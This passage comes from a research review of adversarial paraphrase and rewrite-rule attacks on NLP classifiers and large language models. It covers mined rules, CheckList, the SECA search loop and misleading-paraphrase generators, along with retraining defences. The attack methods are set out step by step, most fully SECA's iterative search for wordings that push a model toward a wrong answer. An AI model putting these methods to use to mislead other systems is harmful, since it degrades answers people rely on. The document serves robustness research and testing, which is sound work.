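A flip rate also differs from the loss of accuracy, because it doesn't count wrong answers that become right. With only two labels, every changed prediction on a misclassified sentence is a correction. Suppose a sentiment classifier gets 800 of 1,000 sentences right, and a rule changes 4% of the right predictions and 4% of the wrong ones. The classifier loses 32 correct labels and gains 8, so the flip rate is 4% but accuracy falls by only 2.4 percentage points. The gain could be larger in practice, since misclassified sentences are often close to the decision boundary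 and their labels are easily changed.

Flips also undercount oversensitivity, since they leave out every changed prediction on an example that the model had already got wrong.

In reading comprehension, some flips may be trivial. Seo and colleagues examined 50 of BiDAF's errors under exact matching, and half were answers with slightly wrong boundaries, such as "1 to 7" instead of "articles 1 to 7". If the researchers scored by exact match, a rule that only shortened an answer like this would count as causing a flip. The published examples are more serious, but nobody has published a breakdown of all 202.

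The sentiment figures are based on Kotzias's IMDB collection, which has only 1,000 sentences, so a flip rate of 1% means about ten sentences at most, and 4% about forty. The rules were also selected for flipping many predictions on the same validation data used to calculate the flip rates, which tends to inflate the rates. The difference between a rule that flips 1% of predictions on reviews and one that flips 2% could easily be chance.

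### Experts against mined rules

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could find such rules without help. They recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. Each worked on the image questions and the film reviews, in two stages.

The experts could reword validation examples and see the model's new predictions. On another screen, they wrote search-and-replace rules. *Supplementary Materials for ACL 2018 Paper* (2018) shows that this screen displayed how many mistakes the current rule and the saved rules caused, along with examples labelled with part-of-speech tags. The experts aimed to cause as many mistakes as possible using only rules that preserved meaning. They could try any number of rules but could choose at most ten. The researchers told them that each task could take about 15 minutes.

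The experts then saw 20 mined rules one at a time and accepted only those that preserved meaning. If an expert accepted more than ten, only the first ten counted.

| | Questions about images | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flipped by the mined rules they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
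| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing mined rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Mined rules accepted, out of 20 | 8.69 | 17.32 |

The accepted rules caused 4.7 times as many mistakes as the experts' rules on images and 3.3 times as many on reviews. The "four times" in the paper's abstract is the average of the two. The introduction's figure of 3 to 4 times is too low for images.

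A single mined rule often flipped more predictions than an expert's whole set. (What NOUN → Which NOUN) flipped 3.9% of predictions on images, compared with 3.0% for the average expert's combined rules. On reviews, (is → was) flipped 4%, compared with 3.3%. The second result is surprising because (is → was) needs no part-of-speech tags and takes seconds to type. Some experts may have thought of it and decided that it changed the meaning, though they later approved most of the mined rules for reviews.

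Experts also had difficulty with tags. Only half of them tried a rule with tags on images, and 36% did on reviews. Without tags, an expert who notices that "Which color" causes errors has to write separate rules for "Which kind", "Which type" and so on, and soon reaches the ten-rule limit.

Adding the experts' rules to the mined rules still raised the total by 1.5 points on images and 1.6 on reviews, about half of what the experts' rules achieved on their own. The mined rules had therefore missed about half of the failures that the experts found.

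### How much the comparison can bear

Each expert judged both sets of rules, so a strict or lenient expert applied roughly the same standard to both. The experts had a reason to be generous towards their own rules, since their task was to cause mistakes. But that would have narrowed the gap, so it can't explain why the mined rules did better.

Some of the accepted rules may not have deserved approval. Sixteen of the rules for reviews won approval from at least 20 of the 26 experts, but only four of the rules for images did. These counts partly depend on which rules each expert saw, because the system recomputed the list after each rejection. But the four image rules, shown in the table above, are enough to flip more than 10% of the predictions. Even without the less popular rules, the mined rules would still cause more than three times as many mistakes as the experts' own.

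Nie objects that the experts should, strictly speaking, have been linguistics students. Linguists might well have thought of more ways to reword a sentence, but they would still have had to guess which rewordings this model couldn't handle. The system found those by automatically searching the validation data.

The time limit is a more serious problem. Fifteen minutes is short for learning an unfamiliar interface, exploring a model and writing ten good rules. A developer might spend days testing a system before release, and the study doesn't show how quickly people would have kept finding new failures with more time. The measured times also leave out the computer time needed to train the translation models and run the search. Finally, everyone wrote rules before reviewing any, so they already knew the task when they began reviewing, which went faster.

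The study does not compare its method with a simpler automatic one, and Ribeiro and colleagues knew of none at the time. A short checklist of contractions, British spellings and doubled punctuation would have been a useful comparison, because it would have included three of the four main rules for questions about images without using any translation models.

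## Whether rewrite rules break other tasks and newer models

Ribeiro and colleagues mined and tested their rules on three tasks. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) tried the method on a fourth, fact verification, using data from the FEVER competition. A system reads a short claim and decides whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or lacks the information to settle it. For example, Wikipedia refutes the claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", since D'Antoni produced the film and Peter Yates directed it. An answer of "supported" or "refuted" earns a point only if the system also returns the sentences that prove it.

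The researchers used the predictions of the competition's best system to mine one set of rules from all 9,999 claims in their development data and another from a sample of 1,000. They also borrowed the 2018 rules for film reviews. They then tested the competition's four best systems and two baselines on the rewritten claims.

### Potency

An error means little if the example itself is faulty. Thorne and colleagues therefore score an attack by its potency, which multiplies the errors by the share of examples that are correct:

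potency = c × average over systems of (1 − score)

An example is correct if it is grammatical, has the right label and follows the competition's guidelines. The researchers estimated c, which raw potency does not include, by checking about 100 random outputs of each method by hand.

On claims rewritten with the rules from the full data, the six systems scored 58.26%, 47.85%, 50.15%, 46.75%, 28.13% and 21.82%. The average is 42.16%, so the raw potency is 57.84%. Of the sampled outputs, 62.5% were correct, which gives a potency of 0.5784 × 0.625 = 36.15%.

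| Source of the claims | Raw potency | Correct examples | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unmodified claims | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Rules mined from all claims | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Rules mined from 1,000 claims | 53.9% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Rules borrowed from film reviews | 47.4% | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Synonym swaps plus a round trip | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

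Unmodified claims rank high because the systems already get many of them wrong. Potency includes those errors, whereas a flip rate counts only answers that were right before the rewrite. So the mined rules can have exposed some real failures even if they rank below unmodified claims.

It's hard to tell how many. Multiplying by c treats errors as equally common on correct and faulty examples, but a wrong label can make a sound answer look like an error. If the systems failed on every faulty example, or 37.5% of the total, only about 20 of the 57.8 points would come from correct examples. The error rate on correct examples would then be 33%, lower than on unmodified claims. The published figures don't rule out this extreme case.

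The 2018 filter aims for rules whose rewrites are equivalent at least 90% of the time, so 62.5% looks like a serious shortfall. Part of the gap comes from the stricter standard, which covers grammar and the label as well as meaning. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too small to explain the gap but makes the differences between the three sets of rules uncertain. The researchers also appear to have skipped the human review that followed the filter in 2018.

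A common fault was replacing "a" with "the". In a made-up example, "Bullitt is a movie" would become "Bullitt is the movie". Other rules changed quantifiers or deleted "only". Edits like these seldom affect whether a film review is positive, but they can easily make a true claim false.

This may be why half of the outputs from the film-review rules were faulty. The systems also made barely more errors on these outputs than on unmodified claims. But a few rules, such as the one that replaces "movie" with "film", worked well on the new task. Yuan and colleagues' synonym rules had transferred much better, but only between models trained for the same task.

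The rules mined from FEVER affected systems other than the one they came from. On the rewritten claims, that system scored about 16 points lower than in the competition, and two other leading systems scored 12 and 15 points lower. The fourth system, which uses a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), scored 1 point higher. These comparisons are rough because the competition used different claims and the rewritten claims include the faulty examples.

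The hand-written rules had the highest potency, but only 19 of the 61 preserve the meaning. The other 42 negate the claim and usually reverse its label, for instance by turning "X was born in Y" into "X was never born". For all but one system, accuracy fell further on negated claims than on reworded ones. So some of the hand-written rules' advantage comes from overstability, which mined rules aren't meant to find.

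When the synonym method passed its sentences through the 2018 translation models, the models' probabilities gave extremely high paraphrase scores to some nonsensical outputs with many repeated words. Thorne and colleagues therefore discarded the top quarter of the ranking as well as the bottom quarter. The semantic score would rate such outputs as perfect, even with its cap.

Mining all 9,999 claims took over two months, compared with about a day for the sample of 1,000. The number of queries grows roughly with the square of the number of examples, because more examples produce more candidate rules and each rule needs testing on more sentences.

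### From mined rules to hand-written tests

By 2020, researchers had largely moved on to pretrained models such as BERT, which learn from a large body of general text before training on a specific task. That year Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who wrote the rewrite-rule paper, worked with Tongshuang Wu and turned from mining rules to helping people write tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method that gives testers a list of abilities to examine, such as handling negation, and three kinds of test. The first kind uses simple examples with known answers. The second makes an edit that should move the prediction in a known direction. The third, called an invariance test, makes an edit that should leave the prediction unchanged.

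These are the invariance tests closest to the mined rules:

| Edit | Task and models | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral word for another ("the nightmare" → "our nightmare") | Sentiment: Microsoft, Google, Amazon | 9.4%, 16.2%, 12.4% |
| The same edit | Sentiment: BERT, RoBERTa | 10.2%, 10.2% |
| A synonym or variant spelling ("organized" → "organised") | Duplicate questions: BERT, RoBERTa | 13.1%, 12.7% |
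| Two neighbouring letters swapped | Duplicate questions: BERT, RoBERTa | 18.2%, 12.0% |
| The same edit | Reading comprehension: BERT | 11.6% |

RoBERTa is related to BERT, and the three companies' models were commercial services. The pretrained models evidently still had the problem. In the reading test, misspelling "duty" as "udty" changed an answer from 7 million to 5 million.

These higher rates aren't directly comparable with the 1% to 4% of correct predictions that single rules flipped in 2018, because an invariance test needs no correct answers and so also counts changes to predictions that were already wrong. In the sentiment tests, a change counts only if the model's probability also moves by more than 0.1. Some edits also change the meaning. "Our nightmare" differs from "the nightmare", though it is no more positive. CheckList's software can also add or remove contractions, but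 the paper gives no failure rates for that edit.

Hand-written tests can catch faults other than oversensitivity, such as misreading "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The three commercial services failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like this one. Hand-written tests can also be reused on other models, whereas a mined rule reflects the weaknesses of the model it came from.

The 2018 experts found few failures without help, but people found many more when they had guidance. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a BERT model. Those with no guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating examples found 6.2. Microsoft's own sentiment team found many unknown bugs in about five hours. But neither study compared hand-written tests with mined rules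 on the same model.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, to recognize duplicate questions and to answer questions about a text. On duplicate questions, every model scored above 89% on the standard test. On the 53 CheckList tests for the task, overall accuracy was as low as 51%, and no model exceeded 95% on even half of those tests. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next. These totals also cover negation, word order and much else, so they are weak evidence about rewording in particular.

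They also found that the best score on paraphrased reading-comprehension questions was only 1.4 points below the same model's score on the standard test, but the gap was 8.1 points on adversarially paraphrased questions.

All of these models are now several generations old.

### Searching with language models

Liang and colleagues brought the search for adversaries to large language models in 2025. Their method, SECA, still requires a text that means the same as the original and makes the model answer wrongly. But language models now do both jobs that the translation models did in 2018. GPT-4.1-Nano writes the paraphrases, and GPT-4.1-Mini gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether each one is equivalent. For a multiple-choice question, the search runs as follows:

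1. It takes the wrong option that the target model considers most likely, say B.
2. The writer model produces several paraphrases of the question.
3. The search keeps those that make the target model more likely to answer B than the best wording so far.
4. The checker compares these with the original question and discards any that aren't equivalent.
5. The wordings that favour B most become the starting points for the next round.

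SECA's repeated rounds can move a wording far from the original. Successful rewordings tend to be longer and use more varied vocabulary, unlike the edits of a few characters that round-trip translation found. SECA also needs the target model's probabilities, so it doesn't treat the model as a complete black box, and it doesn't generalize its results into rules.

The researchers used 347 exam questions for which all seven target models ranked the correct option first. An attack succeeds if the model chooses a wrong option and gives an explanation that another language model judges to be false or unfaithful to the question. These are the shares of questions on which at least one of 30 tries succeeded:

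| Model | Original wording | SECA's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

The original wording also causes failures, because a model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes go wrong in 30 tries. Only the difference between the columns is due to rewording. For GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, the original wording usually caused failures on under 10% of questions in a subject, and SECA raised that rate by at least 20 percentage points in most subjects.

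Some of these successes must have changed the question's meaning, since human annotators rejected 23% to 32% of the pairs that the checker accepted. If the same share of Qwen's failures were invalid, it would still have valid failures on 25% to 28% of questions, well above 10.2%. The invalid share could be higher for Qwen, because the search favours wordings that make the wrong answer more likely, and changing the question's meaning is one way to do that.

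In August 2026, Sharma and colleagues adapted SECA to models that answer from documents supplied with the question. They changed only the question and kept the documents fixed. A language model scored each answer for signs of fabrication, which removed the need for probabilities. The table gives the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful to the documents:

| Model | Financial documents | General topics | Deliberately false documents |
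|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

In the last column, unlike the others, the documents contradict common knowledge, and the model is supposed to follow them anyway. If a new wording makes it give the real-world fact instead, that counts as a failure.

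Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged both equivalence and faithfulness. On 150 sampled examples, its chance-corrected agreement about equivalence was 0.68 with one human annotator and 0.64 with another. The researchers found no general link between a model's size and its resistance to the attacks. But they mainly tested smaller models without extended reasoning, and leave open whether large reasoning models fail in the same way.

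### One rewording or the worst of many

An attack shows whether some wording breaks a model. A person with a question usually types only one wording, so the failure rate for a single paraphrase is closer to ordinary experience. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, report both figures. They trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning of a factual question but cause errors, using another small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, as the practice target. They then tried the paraphrases on questions that larger models had answered correctly:

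| Model | Question set | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5 | PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SimpleQuestions | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | PopQA | 49.8% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | TruthfulQA | 41.9% | 55.2% |

On SimpleQuestions, a single paraphrase misled GPT-5 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five did so 26% of the time. The second figure would be 41% if each paraphrase had an independent chance of success, so the failures cluster on certain questions. Even the figures for one paraphrase probably overstate the risk from ordinary rewording, because the model that wrote the paraphrases was trained to cause errors. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged which paraphrases were equivalent.

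*Same Question, Different Answers* reports results for 13 models on paraphrases that were not designed to mislead. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings. For 15.1% of the problems, it was right on some wordings and wrong on others. Human annotators agreed with 92% to 98% of the equivalence judgements, depending on the dataset, so changes of meaning probably explain only part of these differences.

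The share of mathematics problems with mixed results fell with model size, from 47.6% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 16.5% for the largest. Letting the models reason at length before answering also reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it.

Worst-case figures can look much more alarming. *The Wording Effect* used about 20 rewordings per problem, and GPT-OSS-20B's score on school mathematics fell from 94.8% on the original wording to 38.0% when a problem counted only if the model solved every version. But a model with an independent 5% chance of failing on each of 20 versions would get all of them right only 36% of the time. A worst-case score therefore means little without the number of versions tested. Some of the rewordings also go beyond paraphrase, such as those that retell the problem for an artist or a chef, or split it into a series of smaller questions. *The Wording Effect*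 didn't check its equivalence judgements against human ones.

There is less evidence on newer models, and most of it concerns ordinary rewording. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B each gave the same moral verdict on both versions of a paraphrased scenario in at least 9 of 10 pairs. With only ten pairs, the true rate for any one model could differ from the measured rate by about 20 points.

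*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared four models' choices on 262 prompts and their paraphrases, including one about whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first, though individual choices could still have changed without affecting the average.

A model's answers may vary because the prompt was reworded or because the model answers the same prompt differently each time. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) separates these two effects by asking 15 questions about bird flu in five reformulated versions and running each prompt 30 times. Both models' answers stayed similar in meaning. On 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5's answers were more consistent across reformulations than across repeats of the same prompt. However, a score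 based on similarity in meaning could miss a difference on one important fact.

*AlienBench* (2026), which includes models from late 2026, asks for an imaginary alien creature and scores its originality. Across six wordings of the request, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57, GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 3.20 to 5.40. Each average covers only about ten responses, and replacing "creature" with "organism" may reasonably suggest a different kind of being. The task also has no correct answer, so these results can't show whether rewording makes the models answer wrongly.

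Nobody seems to have published a test of the 2018 rules on current language models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the rules but tests a different attack, which puts phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of film reviews. Testing the old rules again would take little work, since many of them are in print. Many of the old failures have probably disappeared, because words like "which" and "colour" are very common in the text used to train current models. The effect of rules such as (? → ??) is harder to predict, because nobody has established what caused those failures.

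## Whether retraining on rewritten data repaired the failures

Rewrite rules can also produce training data. Changing "color" to "colour" in a question leaves the correct answer alone, so a developer can apply the rule to the training questions and keep the old answers as labels. Ribeiro and colleagues used this kind of data augmentation to repair two of their three models:

1. They took the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, which gave 4 rules for questions about images and 16 for film reviews.
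2. They applied these rules to the training data and retrained each model on the originals plus the rewritten copies.
3. They applied the same rules to validation examples that the model had answered correctly, which gave the sensitivity set. A model without these faults would keep all its answers and have an error rate of zero.
4. They measured errors on the ordinary validation data as well, to check that the repair had done no damage.

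| | Sensitivity set, before | Sensitivity set, after | Validation, before | Validation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 12.6% | 1.4% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| Film reviews | 12.6% | 3.4% | 22.1% | 21.3% |

Retraining cut the error rate on rewritten examples by 89% for images and 73% for reviews. On ordinary examples, errors rose by 1.3 points for images and fell by 0.8 points for reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues consider both changes consistent with retraining from a different random seed, but they don't report how much results vary between seeds.

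### How the copies help

For film reviews, the copies can remove a misleading pattern from the training data. Suppose 300 training reviews each contain either "film" or "movie", and "film" appears mostly in praise. The rules (movie → film) and (film → movie) then add one copy of each review:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "film", originals only | 100 | 50 |
| "movie", originals only | 50 | 100 |
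| "film", originals and copies | 150 | 150 |
| "movie", originals and copies | 150 | 150 |

"Movie" and "film" now each appear equally often with both labels, so neither gives the classifier evidence about the label. This balance requires rules in both directions, because (movie → film) alone would balance "film" but "movie" would still appear more often with the negative label.

For the image model, the rewritten copies supply the "which" questions that its training data lacked. In both cases the repair addresses a likely cause of the failure, but only for the words in the rules. If "flick", which is not in the rules, also appears more often in negative training reviews than in positive ones, it still does after retraining.

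### Gaps in the published figures

The 12.6% for images is hard to reconcile with the separate flip rates of the same four rules, which add up to 11.5%, or at most 11.7% allowing for rounding. If Ribeiro and colleagues applied the rules one at a time, the share of questions that at least one rule flips can't exceed that sum, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same model and the same denominator.

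The paper doesn't establish which of several harmless explanations is right. The researchers may have applied several rules to one question, producing, for example, "Which colour is the jet?", and the combination may flip answers that no single rule flips. They may have left out questions that no rule changes. If 1,000 correctly answered questions gave 910 altered copies, 115 flips would be 11.5% of the questions but 12.6% of the copies. They may also have trained a new copy of the original model for this experiment.

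It is also unclear which model's correct answers were used for the sensitivity set. The original model answered 55.6% of the validation questions correctly, and the retrained model 54.3%. If both were tested on rewrites of the questions the original model got right, the retrained model's 1.4% error rate would mean that it answered at least 54.8% of all the questions correctly when rewritten, compared with 54.3% in the original wording. That is unlikely, so each model was probably tested on rewrites of the questions it had answered correctly itself.

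The experiment also lacks a control model, retrained on the original data with a different seed. The search had selected these rules because they flipped one particular model's predictions on the validation data. A control model would probably have somewhat different weaknesses and make fewer errors on the same rewrites, so some of the improvement could come from retraining alone. Retraining alone is unlikely to explain most of it, because a gap in the training data, such as the missing "which" questions, affects every model trained on that data.

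### From learned rules to lower oversensitivity

The argument that retraining repaired the models has four steps:

1. The accepted rules preserve meaning, so a model that changes its answer on a rewrite is oversensitive.
2. After retraining, the models make far fewer of these errors, even on sentences from outside the training data.
3. They are about as accurate as before on ordinary examples.
4. Retraining therefore made the models less oversensitive.

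The experts' votes support the claim about meaning, with some doubt about looser rules such as (is → was). The error rates support the next two steps. The conclusion is too strong, because the test applied the same rules to new sentences that had produced the training copies. A model trained on "colour" can answer questions that use "colour", but it may be as fragile as before when asked "What is the color of the jet?"

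Testing the retrained models on other rewordings would have taken little work. Ribeiro and colleagues could have trained the sentiment model on 12 of its 16 rules and tested it on the other 4. They also had the rules experts had written and rewordings from online workers, such as "What is the blue van's location?" They report no results for the retrained models on any of these.

Shah, Chen and colleagues later built a test of this kind for image questions in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They collected three human rephrasings of each of 40,000 questions and found that leading models were still brittle.

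Retraining on rewritten copies teaches a model to ignore certain edits, but a model that learns this too broadly may also ignore edits that change the correct answer. Ordinary validation data would reveal little of this, because it rarely contains pairs of similar sentences with different answers.

One defence of the experiment is that a debugging tool only has to remove the bugs it finds. A programmer who fixes a crash tests the fix by rerunning the input that caused it, and nobody expects the fix to prevent unrelated crashes. By that standard, the retraining worked well. A developer can also repeat the process by searching the retrained model for new rules, asking people to vet them, and retraining again.

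This is a fair defence of a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that augmentation "greatly reduced oversensitivity". Repeating the process also helps only if each round leaves fewer failures to find. If a few dozen common edits cause most failures, a few rounds would be enough, but if the failures are spread over thousands of rarer rewordings, each round would fix only a small share of them. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a single round, so we can't tell from their results which is the case.

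### Repairs tested on unfamiliar rewordings

Jia and Liang had already shown in 2017 that testing a repair with the attack that produced the training data can be misleading. They retrained BiDAF on the original examples plus copies with a distracting sentence at the end of the paragraph, and trained a second BiDAF model on the originals alone as a control. They then varied the attack by putting the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

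| Test | F1, trained on originals | F1, trained on originals and copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Same attack | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Varied attack | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining improved the score by 35.6 points against the familiar attack but by only 4.9 against the varied one. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Their experiment concerned overstability, whereas a rewrite rule offers no shortcut as easy as skipping a sentence. But the sensitivity set also tests the retrained model against the attack it was trained on, and there was no test against a varied attack.

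Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, tested free paraphrases of SQuAD questions. They trained a network to reword a question using a suggested word or phrase, such as replacing "incompatible" with "inconsistent". Two people checked each test question, and the researchers kept 1,062 that both judged equivalent to the original. They didn't select questions based on whether a model answered them wrongly.

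They wrote another 56 test questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that *Doctor Who* episodes "have been televised since 1963" and that filming in high definition began in 2009. A model correctly answered "2009" when asked what year the series began being shown in HDTV, but answered "1963" when asked since what year it "has been televised in HDTV".

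For each test, Gan and Ng retrained three models with 25,000 extra machine-made paraphrases. For the hand-written test, these paraphrases also borrowed phrases from the paragraph. The table gives F1 scores, and DrQA is another reading-comprehension model:

| Test questions | Model | Original wording | Reworded | Reworded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine paraphrases | BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
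| Machine paraphrases | DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Machine paraphrases | BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Hand-written | BERT | 89.3 | 63.2 | 73.9 |
| Hand-written | DrQA | 81.0 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| Hand-written | BiDAF | 81.6 | 38.3 | 47.5 |

On the machine paraphrases, BiDAF recovered almost three quarters of the performance it had lost, while BERT and DrQA recovered about a third. These gains are modest given that the same network wrote both the training copies and the test questions. The network can reword a question in many ways, which evidently makes its paraphrases harder to learn than four fixed rules.

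The hand-written questions are a better test of whether the repair carries over to human wording. BERT recovered about 40% of its loss, BiDAF about 20% and DrQA almost nothing. But there were only 56 questions, so BERT's improvement amounts to seven more exactly correct answers and DrQA's to one.

For comparison, *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) tests its repair on sets that other researchers had built. It reports F1 gains over BERT of 1.0 point on Gan and Ng's machine paraphrases and 4.2 points on their hand-written questions. Training BERT on the paraphrasing network's own output produced about the same gain on the machine paraphrases.

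The clearest evidence on transfer comes from dialogue systems. In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019) studied a model that must identify what users want when they ask about alarms or the weather, and pick out details such as times and places. The model handled "When is dusk" correctly but not "When is the sunset".

The researchers generated paraphrases in four ways. Three were round trips, through Spanish or Czech with Facebook's translation system and through Czech with a different system. The fourth was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence and reconstructs it, with noise added in between. They kept only paraphrases that changed the model's view of what the user wanted, and had people label them again and remove the meaningless ones. They then retrained the model on Facebook's round trips of the training data.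 The table shows how often each model got the whole request right:

| Test set | No extra data | With Spanish round trips | With Czech round trips | Five ordinary models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Facebook's system | 21.4% | 41.5% | 32.0% | 23.7% |
| Czech, Facebook's system | 34.2% | 41.4% | 50.7% | 34.0% |
| Czech, different system | 28.4% | 36.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% |
| Noisy autoencoder | 32.8% | 37.5% | 36.5% | 35.4% |
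| Unaltered requests | 87.1% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

Retraining on rewritten data improved results by 16.5 to 20.1 points when the test used the same language and translation system as the training data, and by 3.7 to 10.6 points otherwise. The repair therefore transferred, but much of the benefit was specific to the generator. Transfer to the autoencoder was weakest. On that test, combining five models trained without paraphrases gained 2.6 points, partly because the test consists of sentences that had caused one particular model to fail.

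Einolghozati and colleagues also tried to teach consistency more directly, by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the difference between the model's raw scores for a sentence and for its paraphrase. Combined with round trips through both languages, the penalty gave the best average on the four paraphrase sets, 41.3%, compared with 40.3% for the round trips alone. But accuracy on unaltered requests fell to 83.6%, and the score on the autoencoder's sentences was 32.6%, no better than without any repair.

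In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) compared Bangla sentiment models trained on machine paraphrases, round-trip translations through English, or examples from all their attacks together. Training on all the attacks gave the lowest success rate for every attack, with one tie, but the differences were small. BAE, which uses a language model to fill in replacement words, still succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% and 56.2% after the other two kinds of training.

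These results support using varied training examples, but they don't show how much the training helped, because there are no matching results for models without it. The researchers also used a single random seed and did not have people check whether the attacks preserved meaning.

### Teaching language models to be consistent

Recent work applies the same idea to large language models through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on misleading paraphrases from their own generator. The model's accuracy on reworded text improved on two datasets, whether the test paraphrases came from that generator, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B or Qwen3-8B itself. The 2018 experiment did not test across generators in this way. However, all four generators are language models and may favour similar kinds of rewording, so results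 could differ for human paraphrases.

*RoParQ* (2025) fine-tunes models to reason about paraphrased questions and measures how much their accuracy varies between wordings. After this training, small models were as consistent as much larger models without it, and sometimes more so. Consistency needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that answers every wording equally badly also counts as consistent.

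### Training against every possible rewrite

Data augmentation covers only some of the sentences that a set of rules can produce. If 4 rules match different parts of a sentence, and each can apply or not, the sentence has 16 versions, and with 16 rules it has 65,536. A model that has learned each edit separately may still fail on a combination of them.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, therefore train on an estimate of the worst combination. A user writes each rule as a pattern to match, a set of possible replacements and a maximum number of uses. Rules such as (movie → film) fit this form directly. If R(x) is the set of all permitted rewrites of sentence x, including x itself, y is the correct label and L is the model's loss, training tries to minimize the average over all examples of

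max_{z ∈ R(x)} L(z, y)

Ordinary training minimizes L(x, y), the loss on the sentence as written. The new objective minimizes the loss only on the rewrite in R(x) with the highest loss. Finding that rewrite exactly is often impractical, because R(x) can contain billions of texts when the rules cover spelling mistakes.

One approximation is to search some of the rewrites and use the worst one found, which may underestimate the loss because the search can miss the true worst case. Another is to replace each word with a range that covers all its alternatives and calculate the range of possible outputs. This covers every rewrite, but it may overestimate the loss.

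The invented sentiment classifier from earlier, where a sum below zero meant a negative label, shows how ranges work. If "movie" (−0.3) and "film" (0.3) are interchangeable, that position contributes anything from −0.3 to 0.3:

| Sentence | Range of the sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| This movie/film drags | −0.4 to 0.2 | The label may change |
| This movie/film stinks | −2.0 to −1.4 | The label is always negative |

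Zhang and colleagues call their method A3T. It uses search for edits such as deleting or duplicating a word, which change the length of the sentence, and ranges for substitutions. To test it, they checked every permitted rewrite of each test sentence and counted the sentence as correct only if the model got all of them right. These are the results for film-review sentences when the rules could delete two common function words, duplicate two words and replace two words with synonyms:

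| Training | Accuracy as written | Correct on every rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4% | 42.4% |
| With random rewrites | 81.0% | 46.2% |
| With bad cases found by HotFlip | 81.2% | 51.0% |
| A3T with full search | 77.7% | 59.8% |

Random copies helped very little here, and the strongest method lowered ordinary accuracy by almost five points. On news articles with spelling mistakes, searching for bad cases mattered more than using ranges. Random copies raised the strict score from 60.1% to 68.2%, HotFlip's cases to 84.9%, and A3T to 86.8%.

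These figures don't apply directly to the 2018 repair, which used a few rules and replaced only the first match of each. If Ribeiro and colleagues applied every rule separately to every training sentence, their copies included all the single edits and lacked only combinations of edits.

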